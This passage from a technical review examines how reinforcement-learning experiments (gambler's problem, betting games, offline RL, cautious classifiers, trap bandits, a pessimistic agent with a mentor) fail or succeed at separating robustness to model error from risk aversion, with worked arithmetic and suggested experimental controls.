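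The Wasserstein set depends on how the distance between two balances is measured, which Xu and colleagues' description of the experiment doesn't specify. If every pair of balances is 1 unit apart, the set is the same as the total-variation set. If distance is measured in dollars, the adversary does the most damage to small bets. The two results of a one-dollar bet are 2 dollars apart, so a radius of 0.2 lets the adversary shift 0.1 of probability between them and lower the probability of heads from 0.6 to 0.5. The two results of a 25-dollar bet are 50 dollars apart, so the same radius lowers it only to 0.596. A designer who measured distance in dollars would therefore push the agent towards larger bets without intending to make any claim about the coin.

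### Scarce data and online learning

Shi and Chi (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, return to learning from past records and add a second kind of caution. There may be too few records to describe even the environment that produced them, so the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the value of any action with few records, a technique known as pessimism.

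In the experiment described in the paper's earlier version, from 2022, the gambler starts with a random balance, wants 50 dollars and may make 100 bets. The Kullback-Leibler radius is 0.1, which around a 0.6 coin would allow biases down to about 0.38. The researchers compared the full algorithm with a robust version that had no penalty, over ten repetitions. Since both versions are robust, the comparison measures the benefit of pessimism, not of robustness.

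This distinction affects how to interpret a change in the stakes. If the gambler whose play produced the records rarely staked 25 dollars, a pessimistic agent may avoid that stake just because the records contain few examples of it. It might then bet less than a purely robust agent with the same uncertainty set. The penalty shrinks as records accumulate, but the radius stays at 0.1 unless the designer changes it.

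*Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) studies an agent that has no simulator or recorded data and must learn by repeatedly playing the game with the training coin. To explore, the agent adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The experiment used chi-square and Kullback-Leibler sets and two game lengths, and compared the new algorithms with an earlier robust learner and an ordinary learner, UCB-VI. The results are averages over ten runs.

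The main measure was robust regret, which is the best possible worst-model value minus the worst-model value of the policy the agent used, summed over all games. The new algorithms had lower regret than UCB-VI throughout and needed fewer games to reach a given accuracy, with a larger advantage in longer games. But robust regret scores every agent by the robust objective, which UCB-VI isn't designed to maximise, and it doesn't measure how well the policies would do with any particular new coin.

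The experiment may show more about the speed of learning than about robustness. If the best ordinary policy had a clearly lower worst-model value than the best robust one, UCB-VI would keep losing about the same amount in every game once it had learned, and its total regret would rise in a straight line. Ghosh and colleagues report that every algorithm's regret grew more slowly than that. Either UCB-VI was still learning when the runs ended, or nearly the same policy is best for both objectives in this version of the game, as is the case when the training coin is unfavourable.

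### A contradictory account of the stakes

In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) tested robustness in tree search, a method that plans by simulating many continuations from the current state. They used a smaller version of the game, in which the gambler starts with 5 dollars and tries to reach 10. The agents planned with coins that land heads with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, then played with coins that had different probabilities. The robust versions used total-variation, chi-square and Wasserstein uncertainty sets of radius 0.5. Each plan used 2,000 simulated runs and a discount factor of 0.99, and they repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

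Dam and colleagues report that the robust agents' success rates were steadier when the coin changed, which agrees with the earlier papers, but their explanation is the opposite of Xu and colleagues'. They say the ordinary agent makes one large bet when it plans with a coin of 0.5 or better, and that this "fails catastrophically" with a worse coin. The robust agents supposedly do better because they make a series of smaller bets and preserve their capital.

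The arithmetic of the game contradicts this explanation. The table shows how often each strategy turns 5 dollars into 10, with no limit on the number of bets.

| Coin during play | Stake 1 each time | Stake 5 once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 80% |

A single large bet often loses when the coin is unfavourable, but no other strategy does better. Small bets preserve capital only if the coin is favourable. An agent that does well with unfavourable coins because it is robust must be making large bets. If an agent's success rate collapses with unfavourable coins, it is probably making small bets.

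In a second experiment in the same paper, Dam and colleagues planned with a 0.6 coin and the Wasserstein set, varied the radius from 0.1 to 0.9, and played with coins from 0.2 to 0.8. Agents with small radii won more often when the coin was at least as good as planned, but their win rate dropped sharply when it was worse. Agents with large radii were more consistent and did better with the bad coins. The table's two columns show the same pattern, with the one-dollar bets corresponding to small radii and the single bet to large radii.

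An ordinary agent with a good coin also shouldn't want to bet everything. Even with the discount factor of 0.99, one-dollar bets from 5 dollars are worth about 0.74 with a 0.6 coin and 0.92 with a 0.8 coin, while a single large bet is worth at most 0.6 with the first coin and 0.8 with the second. If the search did choose the large bet, it had not found the best plan, perhaps because 2,000 simulated runs were too few. In that case, the robust agents might differ from the ordinary one partly because their search went wrong in a different way. Alternatively, the paper may have swapped its descriptions of the two strategies. A list of the stakes each agent chose at each balance would settle this, but the main plots show only success rates.

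### How much the evidence supports

The tests with changed coins are good evidence of one kind of robustness. An agent trained on a 0.6 coin that still wins about 40 per cent of the time with a 0.4 coin has kept its performance despite an error in the dynamics, and the solution of the game explains why. The tests don't cover other kinds of error, so an agent that does well with every coin could still do badly if the casino started taking a fee from each win.

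The tests also don't show that an agent needs an uncertainty set to get this benefit. If the adversary can change only the coin, an ordinary agent trained on the lowest bias in the range should match the robust one, so the ordinary agent would be a useful control.

A change in stakes is much weaker evidence. Two of the papers describe robust agents as behaving in opposite ways, and both treat the behaviour as prudent. Large stakes could come from doubt about the coin, a risk measure applied at every toss, a deadline, or fear of sudden bankruptcy. Small stakes could come from confidence in a good coin or from records that contain few large bets. None of the experiments included a risk-averse agent for comparison. In a game that pays only 1 or 0, a static risk measure such as CVaR gives no reason to move away from the policy that wins most often.

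### An experiment that could separate the two properties

A better experiment would keep the game with 25 dollars and a goal of 50 but remove the time limit and the discounting. It would start every game from the same balance, let the adversary change only the coin, and record every stake.

As a control, the experimenter tells the robust agent in half of the games that the coin's bias is 0.6, so the agent plans for only that value. In the other half, the agent knows only that the bias is between 0.4 and 0.6. Robustness should affect the agent's stakes only when the bias is uncertain.

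The other is a reward with more than two possible values. On reaching 50 dollars, the gambler could choose between a prize of 1 and a toss of a second coin, certified as fair, for 2.1 or nothing. The toss is worth 1.05 on average, so an agent that scores its return only by expected value takes it, robust or not. An agent that scores its return by CVaR with α = 2/3 values the toss at 0.525, so it takes the sure prize.

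The table shows what five agents should do, if those that trust their model always use a bias of 0.6 for the main coin.

| Agent | First stake, doubtful coin | First stake, certified coin | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | Toss |
| Static CVaR, trusts the model | 1 | 1 | Sure prize |
| Robust, risk-neutral | 25 | 1 | Toss |
| Robust, static CVaR | 25 | 1 | Sure prize |
| Nested CVaR, trusts the model | 25 | 25 | Sure prize |

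No two rows are the same. The difference between the first two columns shows an agent's doubt about the coin, and the last column shows its attitude to known odds. The published experiments resemble only the first column, which doesn't distinguish the last three agents from one another.

The experimenter could also vary the reward by making losses count for more. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) uses a different betting game in which a factor M multiplies every loss. On a one-dollar bet with a coin that wins with probability 0.6, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.4M. So an ordinary agent stops betting once M is above 1.5, even though it doesn't allow for error in the coin's odds or penalize variation in its rewards. Comparisons between agents therefore have to use the same M.

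The experimenter should test the effect of the spread of returns separately, holding the average fixed. Suppose the second coin pays 2 or nothing, and the experimenter replaces it with one that pays 1.5 or 0.5. The average prize is 1 either way, so a risk-averse agent should pay for the replacement and a risk-neutral agent shouldn't. The experimenter should also report the mean and standard deviation of each agent's returns with the nominal coin, and its mean return with the worst coin in the range. Those figures would show whether a policy narrowed the spread of returns or protected against a bad coin.

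In Xu and colleagues' experiment, 5,000 samples are enough to estimate the coin's bias to within about 0.014, yet the radius stays at 0.2. The set there represents a coin that may change after training, and no number of training tosses can rule that out. An experimenter who varied the amount of data only by raising N would therefore see the robust agent go on staking 25 dollars, just like the agent with nested CVaR.

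The data an agent needs depend on the source of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty is about one fixed coin, the designer should build the range from a confidence interval and show the agent more tosses of that coin. If the casino might switch coins, the agent needs to see many of the coins the casino uses. If 200 of them all had biases between 0.57 and 0.63, the designer would have good reason to shrink the range.

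## Toy domains that separate the two kinds of uncertainty

Other toy tasks come closer to separating robustness from risk aversion than the gambler's problem does. In some, the agent has to learn the odds as it plays. In others, the designers removed chance altogether, or switched off one part of an algorithm to see what it contributed.

### Betting on odds that the agent has to learn

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, test their method on a betting game. The agent starts with 10 units of money and plays six rounds, staking 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units at even money in each. Its return is the money it has at the end. The agent doesn't know the chance of winning a round, which stays the same within a game but differs between games. The mean of this chance under the agent's prior is 10/11, or about 0.91.

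The chance of winning varies widely around that average. Under the prior, it is above 0.99 in about 65 per cent of games but below 0.5 in about 7 per cent. A single loss is therefore strong evidence of a bad game, and an agent that loses the first round should lower its estimate of the chance of winning from 0.91 to 0.45.

Three of the agents in the experiment differ in which kinds of uncertainty they are averse to. The first applies CVaR to the whole return, which reflects both the luck of each round and the doubt about which game it is in, so it is averse to both. The second also uses CVaR but assumes throughout that the chance of winning is exactly 10/11, so it is averse only to chance. The third learns the odds and maximises its average return. Each agent played 2,000 games, with new odds drawn from the prior for each game.

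| Agent | Worst 3% of games, average | Worst 20% of games, average | All games, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to both, α = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Averse to chance only, α = 0.03 | 0.00 | 10.45 | 15.72 |
| Averse to both, α = 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Averse to chance only, α = 0.2 | 0.00 | 19.33 | 39.86 |
| Risk-neutral learner | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |

With α = 0.03, the agent averse to both kinds of uncertainty hardly bets and keeps its 10 units. The agent averse only to chance bets and ends with nothing in the worst 3 per cent of games, because it underestimates how often losses occur together. If the chance of winning were always 10/11, the agent would lose the first two rounds in 0.8 per cent of games and all six in about one game in 1.8 million. Under the prior, it loses the first two in 5 per cent of games and all six in 1.9 per cent.

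With α = 0.2, the two agents score 20.09 and 19.33 on the measure they were trying to maximise. Each figure has a standard error of about 1, so the experiment doesn't show that either is better.

The gap at α = 0.03 also has two possible causes. The agent averse only to chance ignores uncertainty about the odds when it plans, and it never learns, so it still assumes a 10/11 chance of winning after five straight losses. A better comparison would be an agent that updates its estimate after every round and applies CVaR only to the remaining randomness. If that agent lost its first bet, it would lower its estimate to 0.45 and stop betting. Learning alone might therefore close much of the gap.

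The experiment also lacks an agent averse only to model uncertainty, which would take a plain average within each game and apply CVaR across the possible odds. With α = 0.03, this agent would keep its 10 units rather than bet, just like the agent averse to both, because the chance of winning is below about 0.24 in the worst 3 per cent of games. The refusal to bet therefore doesn't show that aversion to chance contributed anything. The missing agent would be more informative at α = 0.2, where the chance of winning averages about 0.58 in the worst fifth of games. It would then bet and ignore the spread of results within each game.

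A theorem in the paper shows how one CVaR score covers both uncertainties. The adversary can still multiply the probability of any run by at most 1/α, but this limit now applies to the combined effect of making bad games more likely and making rounds within a game unlucky. With α = 0.2, the adversary can apply the whole factor of 5 to the probability of a bad game, all of it to bad luck within a game, or a factor of 2 to one and 2.5 to the other. The designer chooses only α, so can't set the agent's caution about each uncertainty separately.

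In a second task from Rigter and colleagues, an agent drives a car across a town on four kinds of road and has to learn their travel times. Under the prior, a stretch of highway takes 4.25 time units on average but sometimes 18, while a stretch of lane averages about 7.2 and never takes more than 8. With α = 0.2, the agent averse to both uncertainties had an average score of 27.8 in its worst fifth of runs, where higher is better. The agent averse only to chance averaged 20.4, no better than the risk-neutral learner's 21.5. Applying a risk measure to fixed odds therefore gave no protection in the bad cases of this task, though whether an agent learns also affects the comparison.

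In both tasks the prior is exactly right, because the experimenters used it to generate the test runs. The results support risk aversion that accounts for uncertainty about the odds, but the experiments don't test what happens when the prior is wrong.

### One penalty for chance and ignorance

In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, the same team (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) later applied a single risk measure to offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions. An ordinary offline agent may choose an action that barely appears in the record because its model wrongly predicts a high reward for it. The team's method, 1R2R, trains several models on the same record. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce.

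For each action, 1R2R draws a set of possible next states from the models and gives more weight to the worst of them, according to the risk measure. The agent then trains on the reweighted results. An action can score badly because its outcome is random or because the models disagree about it.

The method can't tell these apart, as a formula in the paper shows. Let σ_A be the standard deviation due to chance within each model, σ_E the standard deviation of the models' average predictions, and K the rate at which value changes with the next state. Under simplifying assumptions, including normal distributions, the variance of the next state's value is

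K² · (σ_A² + σ_E²)

and the CVaR penalty depends only on the square root of this total. Suppose K = 1 and α = 0.1. If chance contributes 3 and disagreement contributes 4, the combined standard deviation is 5, and the score falls 8.8 below the average. Swapping the two figures changes nothing. Enough data to remove the disagreement would separate the cases, lowering the penalty to 5.3 in the first and to 7.0 in the second.

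The experiments separate the two effects more clearly than the method does. Rigter and colleagues tested a single-model version that is averse only to chance, and a version with several models but no risk aversion. They also tested RAMBO, their earlier method, which trains on pessimistic predictions of the dynamics but maximises the average return. In the currency task, the agent must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline while the exchange rate moves at random. In the HIV task, it chooses doses of two drugs whose effectiveness varies. The table gives the average return over all runs and over the worst tenth (CVaR at α = 0.1).

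| Method | Currency, worst tenth | Currency, average | HIV, worst tenth | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| Single model, averse to chance | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| Several models, no risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In the currency task, aversion to chance accounts for nearly all of the protection. A single model with this aversion reaches 61.3, and using several models adds only 2.7 points, which is within the variation between training runs. RAMBO guards against errors in its model but not against the randomness of the exchange rate. It does well on average but poorly in the worst tenth of outcomes, as expected of a robust, risk-neutral agent when most of the danger comes from chance.

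RAMBO does almost as well as 1R2R on the HIV task, both on average and in the worst tenth of runs. So better results in the worst runs don't prove that an agent is averse to chance, since a more reliable model can improve the whole range of results. The two reduced versions of 1R2R varied too much between training runs to draw a firm conclusion about them.

A third set of tests used simulated robots whose movements involve no chance, so the only real uncertainty was about the model. On one dataset for a hopping robot, 1R2R scored about 93, while the version without risk aversion scored 55. On several other datasets, training failed without the reweighting. In these tests, the risk measure protected the agent against model error.

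The currency task supports risk aversion and the robot tasks support robustness, although the agent runs the same calculation in both. However, Rigter and colleagues tuned the strength of the risk measure by trying policies in the true environment. A designer with only the record couldn't do that, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with a setting chosen in advance. The paper also suggests measures that would let designers adjust the two aversions separately.

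### When only the rewards are in doubt

Another way to separate the two uncertainties is to leave out chance. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) show an agent pictures of handwritten digits and let it choose among eleven actions. Ten of them each name a digit, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The eleventh, "ask for help", always earns 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothes or letters instead.

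Each combination of picture and action has a fixed reward, so an agent that is averse only to randomness has no reason to be cautious. The agent is uncertain about what reward it will get for naming a digit when the picture shows a boot.

The agent represents this uncertainty with neural networks that learned the rewards from the same digits but from different random initializations. It then trains its policy with a method called k-of-N. At each training step, it draws N networks, finds the k under which its current policy gets the least reward, and adjusts the policy to do better under those. The agent plans for the average when k = N and for nearly the worst case when k = 1 and N is large. For large N, the quantity it maximizes is close to CVaR at α = k/N, applied across reward functions instead of across runs.

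Suppose 12 of 20 networks predict that calling a boot "7" will earn 1, and the other eight predict that it will earn 0. An agent that averages the networks values the answer at 0.6 and gives it. An agent that plans for the worst of the 20 values it at 0 and takes the 0.25 instead.

When it planned for one picture at a time, the most robust agent (k = 1, N = 20) asked for help with 89 per cent of clothing pictures and 68 per cent of letters. When it failed to ask about a letter, the letter usually looked like a digit, as O looks like 0. On new pictures of digits it asked only 2 per cent of the time, and all the agents remained at least 96 per cent accurate. A policy based on a single network asked for help with fewer than 2 per cent of clothing pictures.

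The help rate for clothes fell to 29 per cent when the agent planned for all the pictures together. The adversary then had to choose reward functions that were bad on average over thousands of pictures, and couldn't choose the worst ones separately for each boot or shirt. Rectangularity gives an adversary extra power in the same way, by letting it make its choices separately.

The single-network policy is a weak comparison because it takes one network's estimate as correct. Even a risk-neutral agent should ask for help if it estimates that its best answer has less than a one-in-four chance of being right. The proper control averages all the networks (k = N), and some of the later tasks include it.

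One of these tasks has no help action. Choosing digit a earns a + 1 if it is right and loses (a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. If all ten digits are equally likely, every choice averages −0.1. Choosing 0 can gain 1 or lose 0.22, while choosing 9 can gain 10 or lose 1.22. The more robust agents chose lower digits for the clothing pictures. Preferring the narrower spread at the same average looks the same as risk aversion, but here the spread is across reward functions the agent can't rule out.

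The next task restores the help action, which now earns 0.05 when a marker in the picture shows that help is available and always loses 1.22 when it isn't. The robust agents asked for help much more often than the others when it was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and went back to choosing lower digits, so they had learned more than a general habit of choosing the eleventh action.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues added a little noise to the rewards and trained the networks on 1, 10 or 100 per cent of the 60,000 digit pictures. With 1 per cent, making the agent more robust didn't make it ask for help more often. With 10 per cent it did, and the effect was stronger than with the full set. A robust agent prefers the action whose reward it knows best, and 600 noisy examples weren't enough to establish that asking for help always earned 0.25. A robust agent is expected to become bolder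 with more data, but it may first become more cautious if the data are about the safe option.

The last task is a small driving game. The car earns 1 for each space it moves forward, loses 2 for each space in a ditch and loses twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. During training, obstacles appear only in the ditches. They then start to appear on the road, and the agent doesn't know the penalty for hitting one there. The more robust agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the non-robust ones almost always drove at full speed.

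This is evidence of robustness only to uncertain rewards, not uncertain dynamics, because the agent knows exactly how the car will move. The distinction matters little in the one-step picture tasks, where a designer could rewrite "this answer earns 1" as "this answer leads to a winning state". But over many steps, errors in the dynamics also change which situations the agent reaches. According to the paper, handling such errors soundly appears to require policies that depend on the whole history, which soon become too complex to compute.

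Mohammedalamen and colleagues also warn against equating caution with robustness to model uncertainty. Whether a robust policy looks cautious depends on what the agent is uncertain about. They didn't define rewards for the new situations and judged the agents' behaviour in them by whether it seemed sensible. The high help rates therefore show that the agents acted as people might want, but not that they earned more reward.

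### A trap in the better arm

Aryal's experiments use bandits, which are tasks that have no states and in which the agent repeatedly chooses between levers called arms. When the infra-Bayesian agent has only one model to plan for, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

In the first comparison, the agent knows only that one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change at every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per pull than the first arm would have given, whereas always choosing the first arm could average 0.5 less than the second.

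This result is little evidence against Bayesian learning in general. Each classical agent in the comparison was certain of one pair of probabilities, chosen from the corners of the permitted range. A Bayesian agent that treated every permitted pair as equally likely would expect 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, and choose the same arm as the infra-Bayesian agent. Aryal acknowledges this and says the point is how much a classical agent depends on its choice of prior.

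In the second comparison, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The published regret figures imply that this chance is 1 per cent per pull and that each run lasts 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse of the two kinds of world, while the Bayesian agents assign the risky world a probability, which may be wrong.

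| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent with the right prior does as well as the infra-Bayesian agent when risky worlds are common. A Bayesian agent with the wrong prior keeps pulling the trapped arm, usually until the first catastrophe shows it that the world is risky. A version that explores by sampling from its beliefs does hardly better, with a median regret of 595.2.

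A robust agent gives up a lot of reward when risky worlds are rare. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 means it chose the poorer arm on 99 of the 100 pulls. Pulling the trapped arm loses an average of 9.6 per pull in a risky world, while avoiding it loses 0.4 per pull in a safe one. A risk-neutral agent that can't learn more should therefore avoid the arm if it puts the chance of a risky world above 4 per cent. Whether the infra-Bayesian agent is too pessimistic depends on whether the designer has good evidence that the chance is lower.

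A risk-averse agent could also have avoided the trap, so the experiment doesn't show that robustness was necessary. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that 1 per cent of worlds are risky, knows which arm gives more reward, and scores the whole run by CVaR with α = 0.05. If it pulls the better arm until something goes wrong, it expects a catastrophe in about 0.6 per cent of runs. That is enough to make its score for the better arm negative, while the other arm scores about 20, so it chooses the other arm.

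The program also solves Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box based on what it expects the agent to choose. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the result is about environments that depend on the agent's policy and doesn't test worst-case planning.

These are small demonstrations. The program handles a finite number of outcomes and few hypotheses, and it does not handle sequences of states. Aryal notes that the program's regret still grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

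### Asking before doing something new

The agent in the picture tasks asked for help because it was uncertain about the rewards. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves, rather than tests by experiment, that an idealised agent behaves similarly when it is uncertain about its whole model of the world.

The agent builds a Bayesian set, like those described earlier, from a countable list of world-models and plans for the worst model in it. At each step it ranks the models by their updated probability and adds the most probable ones to the set first, until their total probability exceeds β. A higher β can bring more models into the set, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

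Such an agent would rarely explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It compares this value, X, with its own worst-case value, Y, and asks the mentor to choose the action if

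X > Y + Z

where Z is a random positive number. The agent also asks whenever Y is zero.

Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and Z is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. If X is 0.9 and Y is 0.4, the agent asks with probability 0.25. If the designer then raises β and the set grows to include a model under which the agent's best policy is worth only 0.1, the probability of asking rises to 0.4. The agent asks more often because it is more pessimistic about the world, even though it is risk-neutral.

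Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. Both results require that the agent's lists include the true world and the true mentor. As evidence accumulates, the predictions of all the models in the set become nearly the same as the true model's, so Y stops being far too low.

Another theorem shows that, for any event in a chosen class, the designer can set β high enough that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent will never be the one to cause it for the first time. The designer doesn't have to describe the event in advance. This holds because a model can make the same predictions as the true one until the event occurs and then predict no reward ever again. A history without the event gives no evidence against that model, and if β is large enough, the model stays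 in the set.

This protection applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent won't try a valuable new treatment before the mentor does. The protection also ends once there is a precedent. If the mentor regularly makes large bets on a fair coin, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will avoid them.

Cohen and Hutter also point out that standard robust MDP methods assume the agent knows every transition to within some margin of error, but to learn the transitions that lead to disaster, the agent would have to visit the states it is supposed to avoid. Their own agent doesn't need such data, because the mentor supplies the experience. The drawback is that nobody can compute the agent's beliefs exactly in the general case.

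### Matching behaviour to its cause

The table lists what each task varied and the narrowest conclusion that fits the results.

| Task | Uncertainty varied | Behaviour measured | What can be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | Luck in each round and the odds of each game | Money left in the worst 3% and 20% of games | Ignoring doubt about the odds can ruin a risk-averse plan, but learning may explain part of the gap |
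| Currency exchange | Mainly a random exchange rate | Return in the worst tenth of runs | Aversion to chance provides nearly all the protection |
| Robots without random movement | Errors in the learned model | Average score | The risk measure acts as a defence against model error |
| Unfamiliar pictures and driving | Rewards only | Requests for help, choice of digit, speed | Robustness to uncertain rewards can look like risk aversion |
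| Trap bandit | Whether the better arm has a trap | Catastrophes and regret | Worst-case planning protects against a bad prior and is costly in safe worlds; risk aversion could also avoid the trap |
| Pessimistic agent with a mentor (theorems only) | Which world-model is true | Questions to the mentor and first-time events | Worst-model planning can produce requests for help without any dislike of chance |
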